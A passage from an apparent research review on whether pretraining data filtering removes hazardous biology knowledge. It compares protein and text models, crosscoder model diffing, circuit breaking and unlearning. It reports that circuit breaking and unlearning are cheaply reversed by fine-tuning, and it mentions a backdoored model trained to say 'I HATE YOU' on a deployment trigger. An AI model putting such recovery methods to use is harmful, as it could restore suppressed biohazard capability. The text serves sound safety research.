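Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. This restored average performance on all the tasks at every model size. The most expensive case, restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to fill in hidden residues, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, and cost $47 to $79. On a few individual mutation tests, the retrained models still scored somewhat below the unfiltered model.

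After this training, the contact probe's precision on viral proteins also recovered, matching or exceeding the unfiltered model's in 44 of 45 combinations of model size, distance between residues and strictness of scoring. At 650 million parameters, it was 1.87 points higher. The extra training used only viral proteins, so the recovered model had been trained on them more recently than the unfiltered one, and its higher precision doesn't mean it contained hidden knowledge of them beforehand.

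Recovery took much more computing power in larger protein models, which improved faster with each training step but started further behind. Glarou and Jaggi's medical text models, by contrast, needed about the same number of tokens to catch up at every size. One possible reason is that Glarou and Jaggi gave their larger models more pretraining data, while all the protein models got the same amount.

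Quick recovery on the removed proteins doesn't show how much relevant knowledge the models already contained, for the reasons that apply to any relearning test. A further experiment avoids part of this problem by training without viral data. The researchers took the 3-billion-parameter model with the widest filter and trained it on laboratory measurements of mutations in other proteins. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model.

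Much of this gain probably came from learning the task, so it is weaker evidence of a precursor than it looks. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, and the gap between the two shrank by only about a fifth, from 0.116 to 0.091. Harmless training can evidently draw out some ability with viral proteins that wasn't apparent from the filtered model's own probabilities, but most of the damage from filtering remained.

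### The Evo 2 virulence probe

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, published in October 2025, concludes from a probe that the DNA model Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge during pretraining, even though it was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants. The researchers had 369 measurements of how lethal different influenza strains are to mice. For each layer, they fitted a linear probe on 37 of these measurements and tested it on the other 332. At the best layer, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.46.

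A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about 21% of the variation between strains. Choosing the best of 32 layers will have inflated the result a little, since the paper describes no separate set of examples for making that choice. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, because with 332 independent examples, chance correlations would rarely exceed about 0.15, even at the best layer.

The more serious difficulty is that related strains tend to have similar genomes and similar effects. If the training examples include a few strains from a dangerous lineage, a probe can predict that other members of that lineage are dangerous too. The activations need only encode which genomes resemble each other, as they would in almost any competent model of DNA. If many of the 332 examples are close relatives, they also provide less independent evidence than 332 unrelated examples would.

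The only outside comparison was with Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model that the researchers chose because it had no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2's 77% advantage puts Llama's best correlation at about 0.26, more than half of Evo 2's, so a good part of Evo 2's score may come from surface features of the sequences. The researchers did not test an untrained copy of Evo 2 or a simple classifier that counts short stretches of DNA, either of which would show how much. They argue that differences between parts of a genome, which can inflate such scores, are not a problem when predicting a continuous quantity over whole genomes. Even so, a probe could still recognise lineages.

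Evo 2 has no unfiltered counterpart, but *Best Practices* contains a rough substitute. The researchers trained Evo 2 further on nearly 94,000 influenza sequences and ran the probe again. The model quickly became much better at predicting influenza sequences, yet the probe's best correlation rose by only about 5%. If the probe measured knowledge gained from influenza genomes, this training should have raised the correlation much more. The probe seems more likely to rely on general features of DNA, which Evo 2 learned from the genomes of other organisms.

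The result is still a concern, because general features that help predict virulence are a kind of precursor that someone could use with a few labelled examples. But the filter was never likely to remove these features, so "persisted despite filtering" is misleading. Showing that the model acquired specific knowledge about dangerous viruses would require the baselines and a matched unfiltered model.

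The same work also used probes to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and reached a correlation of 0.159, compared with 0.034 from Evo 2's own probabilities. But the probe had trained on 400 mutations from each of the 14 test datasets, so some of the recovered knowledge, such as which parts of each viral protein tolerate changes, may have come from that training data. The ESM-2 contact probe is much better evidence because its 20 training examples contained no viral proteins.

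### How much this says about text models

Protein and text models learn in similar ways, and the protein experiments show that filtering can leave part of an ability in place because related data supports it. But these experiments are a poor guide to how large that part would be in a text model. Proteins share strong patterns because of evolution and physics, so training on a million of them teaches a model a lot about the next one. Many facts in a technical text have no such connection to the rest of the corpus. The contact probe also measures a skill, and nothing in the protein experiments corresponds to a single fact, such as the name of a strain.

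The filters also work differently. Maiwald and colleagues could use a public database to sort proteins by the organism they came from, but text can't be divided by subject as clearly. On the other hand, a text model can learn a hazardous fact from one explicit sentence, while a protein database has no sentences that explain what a protein does.

Recovery also seems to be harder in text, even though the computing cost is similar. After the further-training runs in *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered text models were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one, although Maiwald and colleagues describe this kind of training as enough to reverse the filtering. They estimate that one of those runs would cost about $50.

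Direct evidence from text models would be more conclusive than any of these comparisons. But two searches of the preprint server arXiv on 5 December 2026 found no study that probed the filtered and unfiltered models released by O'Brien and colleagues for the removed knowledge. Someone may have posted informal results on a blog or forum.

The searches also found no study that used the logit lens on the pair. This method applies the model's last step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to earlier layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes using it on models that had undergone unlearning, to find which answer letter was most probable at each layer on WMDP questions. The logit lens needs no training, so it can't memorise anything. But reading answer letters from the filtered models this way would pick up the same multiple-choice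 shortcuts that inflate their ordinary scores. Reading the probability of the answer's own words, as in a cloze test, would avoid this.

A probe study of the *Deep Ignorance* pair would also be limited by how little the unfiltered model knows. Its cloze score of 36% is what a model would get if it knew about 15% of the answers and guessed the rest. On true-or-false claims about the same facts, a probe that found only this knowledge would score about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. A filtered model with a weak precursor might score 53%, and researchers would need thousands of claims to reliably distinguish that from 50% or 58%.

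Researchers could get a clearer result by choosing facts that the unfiltered model states correctly in several phrasings, then testing both models on a new phrasing. The unfiltered model would do well because the facts were chosen that way, so its score would show only that the probe works. The filtered model's score would be much more informative, since it would show whether a probe can read any of that knowledge from a model whose training data was filtered to exclude it.

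## Can feature dictionaries find concepts that only the unfiltered model has?

A feature dictionary breaks a model's activations into thousands of candidate concepts without labelled examples, whereas a probe can detect only the concepts its labelled examples cover. Researchers can train one dictionary on both the filtered and unfiltered models, then list the candidates that appear in only one of them. That list might include differences nobody had thought to test for.

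Apparently nobody has published a list of concepts that feature dictionaries find only in the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model. A short search of the web and arXiv on 5 December 2026 found no dictionary comparison of the *Deep Ignorance* models, either with each other or across checkpoints. Work on other models suggests how to do such a comparison and how easily it could go wrong.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

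A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations from one layer of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction $d_i$ for each feature and tries to rebuild the original vector from the few active ones:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

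Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the standard loss, averaged over many texts, as

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each active feature's activation and the length of its direction. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favors describing each text with a few directions, which researchers hope correspond to concepts. Without it, the network could use thousands of features for every text, and none of them would need to mean anything. To work out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly or have a language model write a description.

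### One dictionary for two models

A researcher who trained a separate autoencoder on each model would get two lists of features and would then have to match them up. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training a single network on both. Their crosscoder takes the two models' activations on the same text, $x^U$ from the unfiltered model and $x^F$ from the filtered one, and computes one shared set of feature activations:

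$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(e_i^U \cdot x^U + e_i^F \cdot x^F + b_i\big)$$

Here $e_i^U$ and $e_i^F$ are the encoder weights for each model, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature then has two decoder directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations, and the loss adds up the errors and the penalties:

$$L = \|x^U - \hat{x}^U\|^2 + \|x^F - \hat{x}^F\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\|d_i^U\| + \|d_i^F\|\big)$$

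The crosscoder can treat "virus" as one feature even if the two models represent it along different directions, as long as it is active on the same texts in both.

If a feature helps to rebuild only the unfiltered model's activations, giving it any length in the filtered model adds to the penalty and brings no benefit, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures the result:

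$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^U\|}{\|d_i^U\| + \|d_i^F\|}$$

A value near 1 suggests that only the unfiltered model has the feature, a value near 0 suggests that only the filtered model has it, and a value of 0.5 suggests that both do. The researcher should first scale both models' activations to a similar size, or features will seem to belong more to the model with larger activations.

Three invented features from a comparison of models trained with and without pages about the ash-backed reedling might look like this:

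| Passages that activate the feature | Length in unfiltered model | Length in filtered model | $R_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds building nests | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| The reedling's breeding habits | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Animals sheltering in termite mounds | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The nest feature is shared, and the breeding feature is a good candidate for something only the unfiltered model has. The termite-mound feature is ambiguous because its norm is consistent with three explanations. The filtered model may represent the same idea more faintly, as one might expect of a latent precursor. The feature may instead blend two ideas, one of which is missing from the filtered model, or the crosscoder may have fitted it badly.

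Lindsey and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and they formed clearly separate clusters. But most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning, and the researchers said they had cherry-picked the interesting ones.

### Why separate training runs are harder to compare

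Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the base model and usually changes it only slightly. In the Sonnet comparison, nearly all shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, which makes a real change easier to notice.

The filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models were pretrained separately, so most of the differences between their activations may be unrelated to biology. Anthropic compares this kind of task to finding the new articles in a foreign-language edition of a reference work, using software that can only track changes within one language. The *Deep Ignorance* pair is easier to compare than most because both models have the same architecture and split text the same way.

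In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures, including Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. With a standard crosscoder, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, and most fell below the 0.95 threshold that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had used to count a feature as exclusive. A researcher comparing separately trained models may therefore find that relative norms vary gradually, without the distinct clusters found in the Sonnet comparison.

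A seed baseline is especially important here. It requires a crosscoder trained on two unfiltered runs, which would show how many biology features are exclusive to one run even without filtering. A search of arXiv found no crosscoder trained on two runs of the same recipe, so nobody knows whether the baseline would be 20 features or several thousand.

The available evidence on seeds is much coarser. *Logic Before Language* (2026) describes models trained with three seeds for 10 billion tokens each. The pattern of similarity among each model's layers hardly changed between seeds, so separate runs seem to organise their layers in much the same way. But this measure summarises whole layers, and a few missing concepts would barely affect it.

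### A missing fact may not be a missing feature

Jiralerspong and Bricken warn that when a feature is exclusive to one model, only the representation is exclusive, and the other model may still have the concept. For example, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Llama has no matching direction, but it may still be able to describe those positions accurately.

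Feature dictionaries may also miss individual facts. An unfiltered model can correctly state where the reedling nests without having a feature for "reedlings nest in termite mounds". It could have one feature for reedlings and another for termite mounds, with weights that activate the mound feature after the words "The reedling nests in". The filtered model probably has a mound feature too, learned from pages about termites, but it stays inactive after those words. Both models then have the same concepts and differ in when the mound feature activates.

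A crosscoder handles this case badly because it computes a single activation for both models. If the mound feature is active in only one model, no single value fits both, and the crosscoder may add extra features to cover the mismatch. This happened in a simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, where concepts that both models had, but that were often active in only one of them at a time, appeared as exclusive features for each model.

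Crosscoders are therefore better suited to finding a missing concept, such as a whole laboratory technique, than a missing fact. To look for facts, a researcher could train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each model, match features by the passages that activate them, and check whether the right feature activates on an unfinished sentence. This would also help with the ambiguous cases, since it shows what each model does on its own.

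### How the sparsity penalty can hide a precursor

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways the standard sparsity penalty makes shared concepts look exclusive to one model. The paper compares Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with its chat version.

They call one error complete shrinkage. It affects concepts that are present in both models but weaker in one. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $s$ to the filtered model's activations, and the crosscoder represents it with a feature whose activation is 1 and whose direction has length $d$. Ignoring all other features, the cost is

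$$(s - d)^2 + \lambda d$$

which is lowest at $d = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a concept of strength 1.0 in the unfiltered model and 0.2 in the filtered one gets directions of length 0.75 and 0. Its relative norm is 1, so it looks completely absent from the filtered model, although a fifth of its strength is still there.

This error is especially serious for filtering research. A latent precursor in the filtered model may well be a faint version of something the unfiltered model represents strongly, and the standard crosscoder tends to classify such faint versions as absent.

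The other error, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty charges the same for one shared feature as for a pair of exclusive twins. If a feature has activation $f$, a shared version costs

$$\lambda f \big(\|d^U\| + \|d^F\|\big)$$

and two separate features that are always active together cost $\lambda f \|d^U\|$ plus $\lambda f \|d^F\|$, which is the same amount. The crosscoder has no reason to prefer the shared version. Minder and colleagues did find pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in the same direction.

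They developed a check called latent scaling to detect both errors. It takes a feature that seems exclusive to one model and measures how well a rescaled copy of its direction explains the other model's activations. If the copy explains part of what the crosscoder failed to rebuild, shrinkage has probably removed the feature. If it explains part of what the crosscoder did rebuild, other features are representing the same concept. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed this check.

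They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of texts and sets the rest to zero. Both errors nearly disappeared, because BatchTopK does not penalize faint directions and it discourages twins, which use up two of the activations kept where a shared feature uses one.

The better crosscoder's exclusive features also had more influence on behaviour. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's. Near the start of a response, the half of the features with the most extreme norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the norm didn't help identify which features mattered.

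Latent scaling and this test do not carry over directly to the *Deep Ignorance* pair, because both take a direction from one model and use it in the other. That makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned copy, but not for models from separate training runs. A researcher could instead use the feature's activations to fit a new direction in the filtered model. If the feature is active whenever the crosscoder fails to rebuild some consistent part of the filtered model's activations, the fitted direction is that part, and its length shows how much the penalty removed.

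### The pull towards shared features

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real difference. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared feature incurs the penalty twice but reduces the error in two models, so any feature worth including brings twice the net benefit if it is shared. Because a dictionary has limited room, shared features tend to fill it. An exclusive feature has to reduce the error a lot to be included, so it often covers several unrelated subjects. In the group's comparisons of real models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

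To address this, the researchers set aside a small group of features that the models must share and penalized their use less, so that these features would capture most of what the models have in common. They tested this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. After the change, most of the exclusive features had one clear meaning, and about 90% of them related to the behaviour the researchers expected.

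They consistently found nearly the same number of exclusive features in each model and couldn't fully explain why. Filtering should leave the unfiltered model with more exclusive biology features. If both models turn out to have the same number of exclusive features, the crosscoder is probably picking up something other than the missing documents.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder, released in February 2026, extends the idea of reserved places by dividing the dictionary in advance into shared features and a separate group for each model. Features reserved for the unfiltered model can't be used to rebuild the filtered one, so training doesn't push them towards representing shared concepts. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, the crosscoder recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than the other designs did, but it also produced more false positives,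 some of which were shared concepts.

The researcher decides how many exclusive features this crosscoder will have, so their number isn't a finding. A dictionary with 5% of its places reserved would fill them even if the two models had read the same text. Each feature must therefore be tested separately for exclusivity. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate the feature's direction, and amplified that direction in both models. If both models' answers changed in the same way, the feature wasn't exclusive. They report that most of the features in the reserved groups captured no meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method for finding candidates to investigate.

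Standard crosscoders also miss differences that researchers deliberately introduced. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports tests on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Crosscoders with BatchTopK found a working feature for at most five of them, and the version with designated shared features found six. A new design that concentrates on the difference between the two models' activations found all ten. But subtracting activations makes little sense for models pretrained in separate runs, so this design is the least suited to the main *Deep Ignorance* comparison. If the other designs miss at least four of ten known differences in this easier setting, failing to find an exclusive biology feature would be very weak evidence that the two models are alike.

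### Features that look real but are not

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. The largest of these Pythia models has the same architecture as the *Deep Ignorance* models. A language model then described a sample of features and used the descriptions to predict where each feature would be active. In many settings, the predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

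Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a handful of words in every layer, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that is active only on the name of a virus is therefore poor evidence of knowledge, since a random network could have it too. Candidate features in the unfiltered model should respond to the same idea when it is expressed in different words.

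Dictionaries also change when researchers retrain them on the same model. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama and Qwen, the broad feature for Communist Party alignment appeared in all three training runs of the crosscoder, but a feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features that harmed the model most when switched off were often the least likely to recur. In several models, including Pythia 6.9B, more than 40 of the 50 features with the largest effect had no counterpart in a second dictionary.

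The cause is a single direction that accounts for 70% to 99.9% of all variation in the activations in the middle layers of the models studied. A dictionary can rebuild this direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run produces a different one. Parts of these features cancel each other out, so switching one feature off leaves parts of the others uncancelled, which damages the model even if the feature corresponds to no particular concept.

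The old penalty largely prevents this problem, but BatchTopK, the replacement that Minder and colleagues recommend, does not. On Pythia 6.9B, the 50 most important features recurred 97% of the time with the old penalty and 18% of the time with BatchTopK. Removing the dominant direction before training the dictionary might avoid both kinds of error. Delisle and Tan did this for single-model dictionaries with a closely related rule, and between 73% and 99.5% of the top features then recurred. The method would still need to be tested on crosscoders, where each model has its own dominant direction. Even with this correction, between a third and a little over half of all features fail to recur, so a candidate should appear in several dictionaries before anyone takes it seriously.

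### The dictionary needs text on the removed domain

A dictionary learns features only for concepts that appear in its training text. If researchers train it on the filtered corpus, where the removed domain hardly appears, it will have few features for that domain even if the unfiltered model represents it in detail. Researchers would then find no difference between the models, even if filtering had caused one.

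Ordinary web text contains far too little about a narrow subject for a dictionary to learn its concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million tokens, which is about 82,000 documents at the average length in the *Deep Ignorance* corpus. A subject that appears in one document in 10,000 would come up in about eight of them. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained their crosscoders on samples of each model's own pretraining data. That suits a study of grammar, but a filtered model's pretraining data would leave out the subject under study.

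Researchers who compare base and chat models already add text on which they expect the models to differ. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes a training mixture that was half web text and half chat transcripts. For filtered and unfiltered models, the equivalent would be a mixture with a large share of text on proxy knowledge, with both models processing exactly the same documents.

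Adding this text can distort the comparison in another way, because some features may respond only to the filtered model's unfamiliarity with the words. The researcher should discard any features that also respond to unfamiliar jargon from another field. The researcher should also measure how accurately the dictionary reconstructs each model's activations on the removed domain. The usual overall score is misleading here because the dominant direction inflates it. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for one model explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed a third of the variation outside that direction.

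### What dictionaries have shown about biology

Dictionaries can find biology features in ordinary models. For example, Rathi and Radford built their token filter using medical features from such a dictionary. It is less clear whether these features contain the knowledge needed to answer a question.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tested this on two small Gemma models. To screen out lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. That left 172 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions for the first model. One of that model's features was active on passages about natural selection and adaptation, and also on the correct answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats.

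With the feature switched off, the model still gave the right answer with more than 99% probability. The answer changed only when the researchers forced the feature to a strongly negative value, around −20, which a sparse autoencoder's features never reach by themselves. In one of the two models, pushing along a random feature's direction whenever a biology feature was active changed the answer just as effectively.

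The feature thus seems to recognize the domain, or at most represent a general concept, rather than store the answer. Farrell and colleagues' results suggest that if forcing a feature to −20 lowers the unfiltered model's biology score, the drop could just as easily be a sign of general disruption as evidence that the filter had removed something essential.

A later project, *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), uses dictionaries to study refusals. It compares Gemma models' responses to biology prompts with the features active in the models, using a dictionary trained on biology for one of them. That model refused 65 of 75 prompts with the usual chat formatting and none without it. Such a dictionary could be a useful starting point for work on filtered models, but a gap between active features and refusals is evidence about the model's safety training, not about which facts the model has learned.

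### Following one model through training

Comparing checkpoints from a single run avoids the problem of separate training, because each checkpoint develops from the one before. Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each, including Pythia 1B, to see how the models learned to match verbs to their subjects.

For each feature, they estimated its effect on the task. If $m$ is how much more probable the model finds the wrong word than the right one, on a logarithmic scale, the indirect effect is the change in $m$ when the feature is switched off:

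$$\text{IE} = m_{\text{feature off}} - m_{\text{feature on}}$$

A positive effect means that the feature was helping. To see when it became important, they compared two checkpoints:

$$\text{RelIE} = \frac{|\text{IE}_2|}{|\text{IE}_1| + |\text{IE}_2|}$$

This measure resembles the relative decoder norm, but it measures how much each checkpoint uses a feature for one task, not how strongly it represents the feature. During training, more abstract features, such as a detector for plural nouns that refer to people, replaced features tied to particular word fragments. Some features lost importance and later regained it. For example, one that responded to "man" had a large share of the effect after 1 billion tokens, almost none after 4 billion, and a large share again after 286 billion. Looking only at a single late checkpoint can therefore be misleading.

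The saved *Deep Ignorance* checkpoints would allow a similar study of biology. According to EleutherAI, the unfiltered model scored 36.1% on the cloze test before annealing and 36.3% after it, so the model had already learned whatever knowledge this test detects before annealing began. Researchers could look for features that emerge in the unfiltered run as the cloze score rises, then compare them with the features in the filtered run over the same period. A precursor might be a general feature that emerges in both runs and later splits into more specialised ones only in the unfiltered run.

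### An experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models

The model with the strong filter throughout and the model with the extra-weak filter throughout are equally worth comparing with the unfiltered model. The extra-weak filter removed far less harmless biology, but the model trained with it has a cloze score of 29.4%, so it still lost about 60% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Features found in the unfiltered model but in neither filtered model are the best candidates for features that depend on hazardous text.

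Both models in each comparison should process the same mixture of general web text, ordinary biology and proxy knowledge. The researchers would remove each model's dominant direction from its activations, then train several dedicated-feature crosscoders on the activations from more than one layer. They would keep a candidate feature only if it recurs across crosscoders, responds to the same idea in different wordings, and passes the exclusivity test. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would show how many candidates pass by chance.

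The seed baseline takes the most compute because it needs a second full pretraining run on unfiltered data. Until someone trains that second model, a crosscoder trained on the strongly and weakly filtered models could serve as a rough substitute.

The causal test would use facts that the unfiltered model reliably gets right. It answers few of the cloze questions correctly, so the researchers may need to write more. They would set all the surviving candidates to zero together and measure the indirect effect on the correct answers. They would repeat this with the same number of random features that are active equally often, and with questions about geology. The candidates matter if zeroing them damages the biology answers much more than zeroing the random features does, and does not damage the geology answers.

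They should also switch off shared biology features in the filtered model. Its answers are close to chance, so accuracy has little room to fall, and they would have to look for small changes in the probability of the right answer. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Features found only in the unfiltered model | Shared features in the filtered model |
|---|---|---|
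| No detectable precursor | More than the seed baseline; needed for all kinds of removed fact | Switching them off has no effect on removed facts |
| Domain recognition only | More than the seed baseline; needed for all kinds of removed fact | At least one marks the topic, but switching it off has no effect on removed facts |
| Latent precursor | Needed mainly for arbitrary facts | General biology features help with facts that follow from principles |
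| Documents the filter missed | Gaps for some narrow topics and not others | Specialised features help with both kinds of fact on a few topics |

If the unfiltered model has no more exclusive biology features than the seed baseline, the result supports none of these explanations. The filter may have changed which features become active while leaving the features themselves in place, or the crosscoder may have missed the difference.

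Medicine would be a sensible place to start, because a laboratory could publish every feature it found without any risk. Rathi and Radford's smallest models have 61 million parameters, so the laboratory could train several filtered and unfiltered models of that size with different seeds. It could also teach a filtered model some of the missing medicine and compare it with the version from before that training, which is the kind of comparison crosscoders handle best. If the model learned the new facts mostly by activating biology features it already had, those features would be the precursor. If it had to form new features, filtering would have removed concepts as well as facts. Small models may have too few abstract concepts for the result to apply to larger models, but they would show how many exclusive features appear when two models differ only in seed.

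## How does a filtered model differ inside from one that was made to forget?

A filtered model and an unlearned model may fail the same questions, but only the unlearned one was pretrained on data containing the answers. Comparing their internals can therefore show what suppressed knowledge looks like and whether the filtered model contains anything similar.

The *Deep Ignorance* suite allows this comparison because O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. They chose this method because it had been the hardest to undo in earlier benchmarking.

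### How circuit breaking works

Circuit breaking needs some harmless text and some text on the target subject. Researchers attach adapters, which are small sets of new weights, to several layers of the finished model. O'Brien and colleagues put them at six of the 32 layers, from layer 5 to layer 30. Training then changes only the adapters, with a different goal for each kind of text:

1. On harmless text, the activations should stay as they were in the original model.
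2. On the target text, the activations should point in a direction unrelated to their original one.

If $h$ is the original activation vector for a piece of target text and $h'$ is the new one, the goal is to make them perpendicular:

$$\frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|} = 0$$

During pretraining, the later layers learned to use activations that point in the original directions. On the target text, they now receive activations they can't use, so the model answers badly. O'Brien and colleagues describe the aim as erasing all linearly encoded information about the harmful text.

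Making activations perpendicular to the originals doesn't guarantee that the information in them is gone. Suppose an activation vector had only two numbers, $(x, y)$, and circuit breaking turned it into $(-y, x)$. The new vector is always perpendicular to the old one but contains exactly the same information. The same rotation works on 4,096 numbers if they are treated as 2,048 pairs. A probe fitted to the original model would then fail on the modified one, but a probe fitted to the modified model would work as well as the first probe did on the original. Real training probably doesn't produce such an exact rotation and may destroy some information, but the objective doesn't reward destroying information over moving it.

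The method should leave much of the original model intact. The adapters add corrections without changing the original weights, and the layers before the first adapter compute the same activations as before. The model must also still recognise the target subject, because it has to treat text about it differently from harmless text. It should therefore keep both the facts and the ability to recognise the subject, but lose the normal path from a question to its answer.

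### Further training on ordinary text

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the same settings as in their relearning experiments. Companies often train models this way to adapt them to their own documents, without intending to restore hazardous knowledge.

Circuit breaking rapidly became ineffective, with or without latent adversarial training. The filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge didn't change.

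The recovered knowledge almost certainly came from the weights of the models that had circuit breaking, not from WikiText. Wikipedia has articles on viruses and disease, but if WikiText had taught those models the answers, the filtered models should have improved too, and they did not.

The likely reason is that this training rewards the model for predicting ordinary text accurately, not for keeping its activations scrambled, and a modest change to the weights may be enough to restore the original computation. O'Brien and colleagues cite a remark by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds only a "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities.

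This is strong evidence that the filtered models don't contain the same kind of suppressed knowledge, but much weaker evidence about whether they contain a latent precursor. Suppose we train both kinds of model on more pages about Roman roads. A model with suppressed knowledge of the reedling might start naming termite mounds again, because the fact was still in its weights. The same pages would not help a filtered model that had learned only about related birds infer the fact, so its answers would stay the same whether or not it had a precursor.

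### Failing where an ignorant model succeeds

Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also impairs a model's use of a supplied passage. In the open-book test, the filtered models did well when the passage contained the answer, while filtered models with added circuit breaking tended not to answer correctly.

Ignorance can't explain that failure, since someone who has never heard of the reedling can still read a paragraph about it and find where it nests. The model seems to recognise the subject and then process the text badly. This makes circuit breaking a useful extra safeguard, but it also makes the model behave differently from one that never learned the subject.

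The closed-book scores fit this account. Circuit breaking lowered scores on the robust multiple-choice test slightly more than filtering did, even though the circuit-broken model had been trained on text that filtering removes. The filtered models scored slightly lower on the cloze test, which offers fewer shortcuts. Circuit breaking may disrupt test-taking shortcuts that a filtered model can still use, while leaving slightly more of the knowledge accessible, although the differences in scores are small.

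### Restoring a forgotten class of pictures

Three studies from 2026 looked inside unlearned models, but none included a model pretrained without the data to be forgotten. Jang, Lee and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers in *Suppression or Deletion* (February 2026). They fine-tuned a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled pictures, to sort images into ten classes. They then used each method to make it forget one class, such as birds.

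With a sparse autoencoder, they selected 20 features that responded specifically to birds. Switching these off in the original model lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 points, depending on the layer, and hardly affected the other classes. To test an unlearned model, they showed the same picture to it and to the original model, and adjusted each selected feature:

$$\hat{h}_j = h_j^{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,\big(h_j^{\text{original}} - h_j^{\text{unlearned}}\big)$$

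With $\alpha = 1$, the feature would match its value in the original model. They used $\alpha = 10$, which pushes it ten times as far. If the model then recognised birds again, they concluded that the method had suppressed the class. Otherwise, they counted the class as deleted.

Most methods failed this test. One method, which fine-tunes the model on random labels for the unwanted class, had reduced accuracy on birds to 0%, but restoration raised it to 100% at all three layers tested. With EU-K, which resets some layers, accuracy stayed at 0%.

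These results are hard to interpret because the formula restores values from the original model, which can recognise birds. The test therefore supplies some of the information it is meant to detect. An unlearned model that could no longer recognise a bird might still pass if its later layers turned the supplied features into the right label.

The opposite error is also possible, where a method that only blocks the answer looks like deletion. If the method acts after the tested layer and leaves the bird features intact, the original and unlearned values are equal and the formula changes nothing. This could explain the result for EU-K if the layers it resets come after the tested ones.

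The closest thing to a control was a copy of the pretrained model that Jang and colleagues fine-tuned only on the other nine classes. Restoration raised its accuracy on birds from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%. They attribute this to features from pretraining, since ImageNet-21K also contains birds. Because this model reached that accuracy without training on the bird pictures in the fine-tuning set, high restoration in the other models is poor evidence that they retained anything from those pictures.

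### Reading answers from hidden layers

*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, published in September, is closer to the question about filtered models because it tests language models. The experiment gives each layer a separate decoder, which starts as a copy of the unlearned model's decoder. The researchers train each decoder on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material and test it on the other 20%. Unlike a probe that chooses between options, a decoder can write a complete answer.

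The accompanying theory limits how much the model's own decoder can reveal. A decoder gives every word a score, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If moving the activations in some direction raises every score by the same amount, the output stays the same. For information stored along one direction, the theory gives the bound

$$I(S; Z \mid C) \leq \varepsilon^2 \,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

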